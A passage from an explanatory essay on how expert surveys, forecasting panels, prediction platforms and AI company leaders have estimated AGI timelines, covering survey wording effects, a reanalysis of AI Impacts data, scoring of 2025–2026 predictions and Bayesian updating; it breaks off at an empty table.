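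Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Another question provides some evidence against this. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians. If the difficulty of physical work explained the late dates, respondents would probably have named more nurses and electricians and fewer mathematicians. They may also have chosen computer and mathematical work because they think their own jobs are especially hard.

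The preceding questions about particular jobs are a more likely reason, because such examples make people notice obstacles. In the last of those questions, respondents even had to think of one of the hardest jobs to automate, while people asked about "every task" were given no examples. If so, the later dates might reflect more careful thought, or respondents might have been led to dwell too much on the hardest cases, and we cannot tell which from the surveys.

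Many respondents probably did not have a settled date in mind before AI Impacts asked for one. Wording moved the combined 50% year by 69 years, and the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities moved it by 17. By comparison, the largest change in the HLMI date between two surveys was 13 years. The year 2047, often quoted as when experts expect human-level AI, is the answer to only one of two nearly equivalent questions. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only 2047, and none gave only the later date.

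### What changes under a different analysis

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to test how much the published dates depend on how Grace and colleagues processed the data. He first checked the gamma curves fitted to each respondent's answers. Most fit acceptably, but more than 15% fit very badly, usually because the curve matched only two of the respondent's three answers. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

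The fault is partly in how the computer measures errors. It treats a difference of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change of belief than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski tried a measure that corrects for this, and then a more flexible family of curves that passes exactly through all three answers. Neither changed the combined result much.

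The method of averaging matters far more. Adamczewski compared the mean of the respondents' probabilities with the median, the probability given by the respondent in the middle. If three out of ten researchers think a milestone is 90% likely by 2040 and seven think it is 1% likely, the mean is about 28% and the median is 1%. If seven out of ten consider it certain by 2150 and three give it no chance, the median is 100%, but the mean is only 70% and can't reach 80% unless the three change their minds.

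Opinions about full automation really are divided like this. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The mean therefore rises early, because of the optimists, and then takes centuries to approach certainty:

| Questions used | Method of averaging | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
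| Both, weighted equally | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts the 50% year for full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The last row combines two changes, since Adamczewski also pooled the two questions, viewing them as one question asked in different ways. With both changes, the 50% year is 26 years later than the date usually quoted. But the 80% year is earlier than for HLMI alone, because the median gives no extra weight to people who gave extremely late dates.

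The 2073 estimate depends on two uncertain choices of method, so it is not a correction of 2047. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it largely because it gives the same answer whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He has moderate confidence in pooling the questions, which makes sense if respondents' real views lie somewhere between their answers to the two. If many of them misread the question about full automation, for example by estimating when employers would actually replace all workers, it would be better to leave those answers out.

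He is much more confident that a summary should show how far the respondents disagree. The middle half of his pooled responses ranges from 1% to 60% for the chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for the chance by 2103. The narrow band around the combined curve in earlier charts showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average opinion. It gets narrower as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. A band wide enough to contain 95% of individual opinions would cover almost the whole chart.

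The researchers seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much their views on HLMI differed from those of a typical AI researcher, only 10% said "a lot".

### Who answers, and what they know about forecasting

The survey's response rate was 15%, so the respondents could differ from the researchers who did not reply. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly argued that people who do not worry about AI were probably less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. A similar survey of AI researchers by another group had a response rate of 4%.

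The objection is mainly about answers on risk, and AI Impacts has a good reply to it. Respondents who had given the subject little thought gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. The known biases in the dates are modest, and not all of them make AI seem closer. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but people with that background were only 84% as likely as average to respond, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate.

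A bigger problem is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its progress. A researcher may know a great deal about image recognition but have no practice in assigning probabilities to events decades away, or in judging how investment and regulation will affect the pace of research. Only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues do not treat the results as a reliable guide to the truth, and AI Impacts points out that answers this varied must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the combined forecast may still be better than a typical individual one. The combined forecast now looks far off on at least one question. In the 2024 survey, Todd reports, the median forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about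 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

AI Impacts defends asking anyway because governments can't avoid guessing. When they regulate a technology now or leave it alone, they already assume something about when it will matter, and the rough guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than an unstated assumption. This is a fair defence of running the survey. It also implies that officials should use the results to decide whether to prepare for a range of dates, not to pick one.

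### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them researchers. 76% of the respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. This does not necessarily contradict dates as early as 2047, because new approaches could also lead to AGI.

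Because the AAAI question was about a method and the HLMI question is about a date, someone can doubt that larger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect researchers to find what is missing within two decades. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing human-level AI by 2047 and, if it fails, gives new ideas a 40% chance of succeeding by the same year. Her doubt about scaling places her with the 76%, but her overall probability is 20% + 80% × 40% = 52%, so her median is about 2047. It is plausible that important new ideas will appear in that time, since the Transformer was less than eight years old when the AAAI panel published its results.

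It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. The first reasoning models had come out six months earlier, and respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether training models to reason at length was a form of scaling or a new approach. The survey's results conflict more directly with forecasts of AGI within a few years, which leave less time for new ideas, though a forecaster can reply that AI will help find them.

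### Results that were old when they appeared

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered in October of that year, and the first version of the paper came out in January 2024, a delay that did little harm. The peer-reviewed version by Grace and colleagues appeared about two years after the survey with the same dates in its abstract, so a reader who finds it now could easily mistake 2047 for a recent estimate.

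The 2024 survey was even more out of date when it was published. Nearly two years passed between the answers and their publication, and in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon". The best models scored about 143 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the respondents answered, and the record was above 162 by June 2026. The respondents might have given much earlier dates if they had seen AI agents complete tasks that take a person several days, or AI write most of the code at leading companies. The survey is still useful for measuring how opinion changed between 2023 and 2024, but it cannot show what AI researchers think at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered in April and May 2026, so its forecasts are more than a year newer.

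## How forecasters, prediction platforms and company leaders have moved their dates

Several smaller groups revise their forecasts much more often than AI Impacts runs its surveys. Most moved their dates earlier after ChatGPT came out, somewhat later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. They still disagree by about two decades, and all have incentives or blind spots that could bias their answers.

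### The expert panel and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and specialists in AI policy, and these four groups gave much the same forecasts in the first three surveys. Only 20 of the experts worked for one of five leading AI companies at the start, so few have a direct stake in optimism.

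The panel itself decides by majority when a system meets the institute's definition of AGI. The system must outperform strong professionals of 2025 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job, so an AI that met this standard in every other job but on only 85% of an air traffic controller's tasks would fail. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost.

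If AGI arrives this century, which both groups consider 80% likely, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the same condition, the median expert gives it a 75% chance of arriving by 2065. Without that condition, the experts' probabilities are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced these results as "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", but it had no earlier AGI dates from the panel to compare them with. The only question it repeated from the first survey was about AI's overall impact by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06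 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most respondents hardly changed their forecasts, though about 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

In a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. The panel's superforecasters now give about 40% by 2047 without the assumption about this century. The 2022 definition of AGI included robotics, so part of the difference may come from the definition.

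The institute also corrected how it reported one question from the first survey. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally gave 23% as the average expert's probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of progress at the end of 2030.

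In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal explains that the chance a panellist gives rapid progress can be far from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should then predict that 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, of the panel will choose "rapid". If she predicted 23% with the same view of her colleagues, that would mean she gives rapid progress only a 4% chance.

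The institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the design because a prediction about the panel's later verdict can be scored, and it pointed out that its main findings do not depend on this question. Both points are fair, but even with the new wording, nobody knows what the 23% measures, because at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question and others probably did too. The AGI question is less prone to this problem because it asks for a probability, though some panellists may have given later dates to allow time for their colleagues to be convinced.

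### Metaculus and the model car

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines the answers and scores each participant for accuracy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* notes that this gives people a reason to revise their forecasts as news comes in. The platform's main AGI question comes from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single, unified system must be able to do four things:

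- pass as human in a two-hour conversation, including images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- answer 90% of a broad set of exam-style questions correctly, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Manifold's market of the same name copies these criteria and the rules for settling the question. It can be settled by a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass all four tests, or a majority vote by Barnett and two experts he chooses. Current models could presumably pass the last two tests, so the date depends mainly on the conversation and car tests.

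In 2020 the median was about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it was about five. It has since moved in both directions:

| Reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 7 years |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5 years |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2033 | – | 8 years |
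| 80,000 Hours, February 2026 | 2033 | Starts in 2029 | About 7 years |
| Metaculus, between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 4 years |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | April 2030 | – | 3.4 years |

The latest median is in 2030, only 11 days later than the February 2025 median, but forecasters have in effect moved their forecast three or four years earlier. In February 2025 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, and it didn't. If they had removed that 25% and changed nothing else, the median would now be where the old curve reached 62.5%, around 2033 or 2034.

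The robot test, which requires building a model car, probably makes the forecast date for general AI later. In the same 2026 reading that put general AI in November 2030, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI 28 months later, in January 2030. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence ten months before an AI that can build the model car, though adding medians is a rough method and far fewer people had answered the superintelligence question. In July 2023, the forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, so that date has also moved later.

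In April 2026, the average forecast from Manifold's traders, who use play money, was 2036 on the same criteria. A long tail of late dates pulls an average later than a median, so the two platforms may not have disagreed much.

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It also warns that skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to a new technology decades away. Two groups with good records show how much the choice of forecasters matters. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance that these same criteria would be met by about 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of the gap. But Samotsvety's members had probably thought AI was important before they studied it, so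 their earlier date could reflect what they learned, the views they started with, or both.

### Company leaders and their staff

The heads of AI companies have mostly given earlier dates than any panel. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. Another of his earlier estimates was three to five years. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* that he expected it within two to three years. His forecast therefore moved from 2030–2035 in August 2025 to late 2028–late 2029 in October 2026. He sets a high standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

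His co-founder Shane Legg is one of the few leaders to attach a probability to a year. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This is presumably an easier milestone than Hassabis's, judging by its name.

Elon Musk's forecast for when AI will surpass all people has hardly changed. In December 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any individual person before 2026, and perhaps smarter than all people by 2027 or 2028. Jin (2026) reports in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* that in September 2026 Musk expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which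 ends in January 2029.

AI company leaders have a reason to exaggerate, because they want to raise money and attract staff, but they also see models months before outsiders do. Todd finds that over the 18 months to October 2026 they were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups expected too little progress. That record is a reason to take their statements about the next year seriously, but it is weaker support for their AGI dates, because a leader who is right about next year's coding tools could still be wrong about how soon AI will match people at everything else.

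Anthropic's staff also expect fast progress. In *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly over how fast it will improve. Staff may expect faster progress because they have watched AI improve from inside the company, or because people who expect slow progress are less likely to join. The survey cannot separate these explanations. A Nobel-level discovery is a much easier milestone than AGI, since AI would need to excel in only one field.

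### Researchers who publish dated forecasts

The forecasting company FutureSearch looked for people who had published at least two precise forecasts with similar definitions. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasts from 15 people and groups, including Yoshua Bengio, Hassabis, Cotra and Metaculus. The shared milestone is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that some of their forecasts fit this definition only loosely.

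Most of the 15 moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, with Tamay Besiroglu among the exceptions. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast gave an earlier date.

Ryan Greenblatt gave one reason for the caution in 2025. He had thought that by August models might be able to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but there was no very large jump, and GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of little more than two hours.

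When everyone moves their forecasts in the same direction for months, they may be reacting too slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, but thinks that in three months she will be equally likely to say 40% or 60%. Her best estimate today is then 50%, and she should say so now. FutureSearch makes this point about its own forecasts, after noticing that it could guess which way they would move next.

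### The revisions of November 2026

After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, several well-known people gave much earlier dates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He seems unlikely to be promoting the company's products, as insiders are often suspected of doing, because he wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models from theft.

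Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, draws heavily on AI's success in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does, because companies want a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Researchers already knew about attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, before 2017, and an AI researcher Patel consulted thinks someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. A tireless search through known ideas might have found it, but would also have needed a lot of computing power, because the Transformer's advantage is small in small training runs.

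Patel's forecast does not depend on today's models being good at ordinary jobs. When a reader objected that AI was not transforming his work, Patel (2026) agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. He thinks it naive to conclude that a model like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

These revisions are not independent. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied partly on METR's report, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for helping him research and write his essay. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already coming to think that enormous changes might be months away, and *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) cites Christiano's interview as a further reason. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors that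 bring its AGI date closer. A mistake in METR's report could therefore have affected all of these forecasts, so their agreement adds less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of these people were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

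### The sceptics

Tadepalli also believes people are revising their forecasts too quickly. He argues that extra computing power for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and that faster AI research need not lead to AI that beats experts in every field. He rejects 2027 but doesn't propose another date, so his argument is compatible with superintelligence in the early 2030s or much later.

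In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He and Besiroglu had previously put AGI in 2045 or later, so his forecast seems to have moved earlier, though AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

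Erdil is known as a sceptic, but he gives this explosion about the same chance of happening by 2029 as LEAP's median expert gives AGI by 2039. His milestone is harder in one respect, because AI must beat the best experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals. By late 2026, well-known sceptics in AI forecasting could expect faster progress than the typical expert had expected that spring.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error in the LEAP report, is far more sceptical. Even the "slow" scenario in that question includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Commenting on titotal's article in 2025, Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. Bouchard's main evidence was that the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032 and that a Morgan Stanley analyst expected one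 around 2035. These forecasts support Bouchard's complaint that the scenario was too ambitious to be the slowest option, but not odds of one in a thousand, because a median of 2032 leaves a substantial chance of arrival by 2030.

### How much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 is definition

The early date is the AI Futures Project's forecast for an AI that can take over AI research, and the late one is LEAP's forecast for an AI that beats most professionals in every desk job. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same people answer both questions, which is what it would take to isolate the effect of the definitions. The two groups' other answers do allow a rough estimate of that effect.

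The AI Futures forecasters see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028. It might then take a year or two for a company to sell such a system cheaply enough and for most of LEAP's panellists to agree that it qualifies, so the forecasters would probably answer LEAP's question with a year around 2030. On that estimate, about three of the 23 years between the two forecasts come from different definitions and the other 20 from disagreement.

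LEAP's experts would divide the 23-year gap differently. They expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030 and AGI to arrive twenty years later, and would presumably put an AI that takes over AI research between the two. If they chose 2040 for that milestone, definitions would account for ten of the 23 years and disagreement for the other 13. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the milestones will arrive close together, while people who doubt it expect them to be far apart, so the two groups also disagree about how much the definitions matter.

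LEAP's panellists also answered six months before METR's report. Between February and December 2026, the Metaculus median moved about three years earlier, but a similar shift would still leave the LEAP experts' forecast in the late 2040s. The LEAP white paper attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Kokotajlo and Erdil have both given odds that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil puts it at 20%, and they agree that this is not a huge difference. Medians make such differences look much larger. Two forecasters might agree that, if there is no explosion before 2029, AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2045. If one gives the explosion a 55% chance, her median is before 2029. If the other gives it 20%, he needs another 30 of the remaining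 80 percentage points to reach his median, which might take until about 2040. Their medians are then more than a decade apart, although they disagree only about whether an explosion will happen in the next two years.

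## How past forecasts have fared and how forecasters handle uncertainty

Many predictions about AI came due in 2025 and 2026 and can now be scored, unlike a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2047. In most of them, forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exceptions are the deadlines that company leaders announced and predictions about how the public would react.

### Scores for 2025 and 2026

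A survey asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to predict what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd made a similar comparison for his own forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

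| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert = 1), end of 2025 | Survey median | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
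| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in a model released in April |
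| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July |

The survey respondents predicted benchmark scores well. Their one clear overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, puzzled Epoch AI, which doubted that faulty questions were the cause. OpenAI later found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which makes that explanation more likely. The respondents may therefore have judged the models' abilities correctly but not accounted for flaws in the benchmark.

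Respondents did much worse on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7bn, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4bn. But many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2bn. Revenue in fact grew 4.8-fold.

Todd had expected higher scores on FrontierMath than most of the panel did, yet his forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was lower than the score survey respondents had correctly predicted for the end of 2025. He thinks he went wrong partly by misreading low scores. On the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% for the next four years, but steady gains in ability would produce about 8%,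 15%, 26% and 42%.

The panel's forecast for the time horizon went out of date even faster. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in early April 2026, reached 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published that result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd's prediction of 6 hours by the end of the year still looked about right in October.

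On 14 January 2026, Cotra made a similar forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40. By 5 March she considered this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November results put models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, or 40 hours. That is at the top of her January range but far below her March guess. She may have overcorrected, though nobody can measure horizons this long precisely.

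### Predictions that ran late

Company leaders were usually too early. Todd finds that people would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised within six months would take between six and 18. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed:

- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
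- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's much older one that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021

The one successful prediction was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The two verdicts are compatible because the site selects the most prominent predictions and treats one that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true.

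Anthropic's official forecast is also nearly due. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in August 2025 that such a system would be "buildable end of 2026", according to *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of the forecast. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, which suggests that this forecast will also prove too early.

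*AI 2027* was more accurate than most forecasts, although it described an unusually fast path. The AI Futures Project compares the pace of each measurable trend with the scenario's. Kokotajlo and colleagues put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in April 2026, and by August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest company earned $38bn a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65bn a year at that time.

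Critics such as the newsletter Second Thoughts think the 65% average hides the most important failure, because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's uplift to the pace of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken their prediction. In August they still rated uplift as far behind schedule, but in November, after METR's report, they judged it to be five months ahead. Progress alone is unlikely to explain such a reversal within three months. More likely, nobody can measure uplift well enough to say whether the scenario was right about it.

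Naam finds that the scenario implied 80% horizons more than 110 times longer than those on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, though his comparison has the weaknesses already described. Some of the scenario's political predictions also failed. It predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and given them priority for computing power, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of this. The scenario's largest error was to overestimate public attention, and the survey respondents made the same mistake. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

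Todd reports that most forecasters were right to expect AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. He had written in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. AI can therefore improve quickly on tests while the wider economy changes little, at least for a year or two.

### The mathematics miss

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the December 2024 survey it was about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI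 agents worked on it together, at a cost of many millions of dollars, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

Forecasters who followed AI more closely did only somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035, though that question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected a solution much sooner, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

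One surprise cannot prove that a 10% forecast was wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. But AI has also made progress on many other problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) used a language model to review papers in which AI had done substantial work, and found 717 records of named open problems. Of the 329 with a known date, 92 were from before 2000. The panel's benchmark forecasts were also much too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and it passed both scores in 2026.

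Todd had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. By May 2026 there was good evidence against this, because AI had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". He bet that progress was not about to level off, and the Navier–Stokes solution followed less than four months later.

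AI researchers have done much better on some other milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the predictions from the 2016 survey and found six that were too early and six that were too late. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% range, because AI had still not done it. A group can be right on average across many milestones and still be wrong by decades about an important one.

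### What a good benchmark record is worth

Accurate benchmark forecasts show that a forecaster understands how fast models improve on tests, but they are much weaker evidence that the forecaster's date for AGI is right. In the survey about 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others did. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of the group with later dates could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's dates.

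Forecasters who agree about test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean, which Epoch AI considers a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are easier than real work. The tasks rarely penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource, and their settings seldom change unless the AI changes them. A forecaster could therefore predict the time horizon on these tasks perfectly and still not know how long AI will take to cope with harsher conditions.

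Revenue is better evidence of usefulness, because customers pay only for what they value, and AI revenue has grown faster than even optimists expected. That growth still doesn't show that AI is close to replacing most workers. Americans earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so AI companies could take in $100 billion by making a small part of that work easier.

Most of these forecasts also extended only one or two years ahead, and small errors grow with time. If one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every four months and another expects it to double every five, their predictions will differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year, which METR's measurements could hardly detect, and by a factor of eight after five years.

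### Updating on a surprising result

Careful forecasters decide in advance how probable each result would be under the rival explanations. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if A is true / probability of the result if B is true)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress follows either a fast or a slow trend and gives odds of 1 to 3 on the fast one, which is a 25% chance. She thinks the next model has a 60% chance of an exceptionally good result if the fast trend is right and a 10% chance if the slow one is. If the model gets that result, the likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. She multiplies her odds by 6 to get 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance of the fast trend.

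If the result is ordinary, the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 90%, or 0.44, and the fast trend drops to 13%. To get her forecast for a milestone, she averages its chances under the two trends, weighted by how likely she thinks each trend is:

| Chance of the milestone by the end of | If fast | If slow | Before the result | After an exceptional result | After an ordinary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
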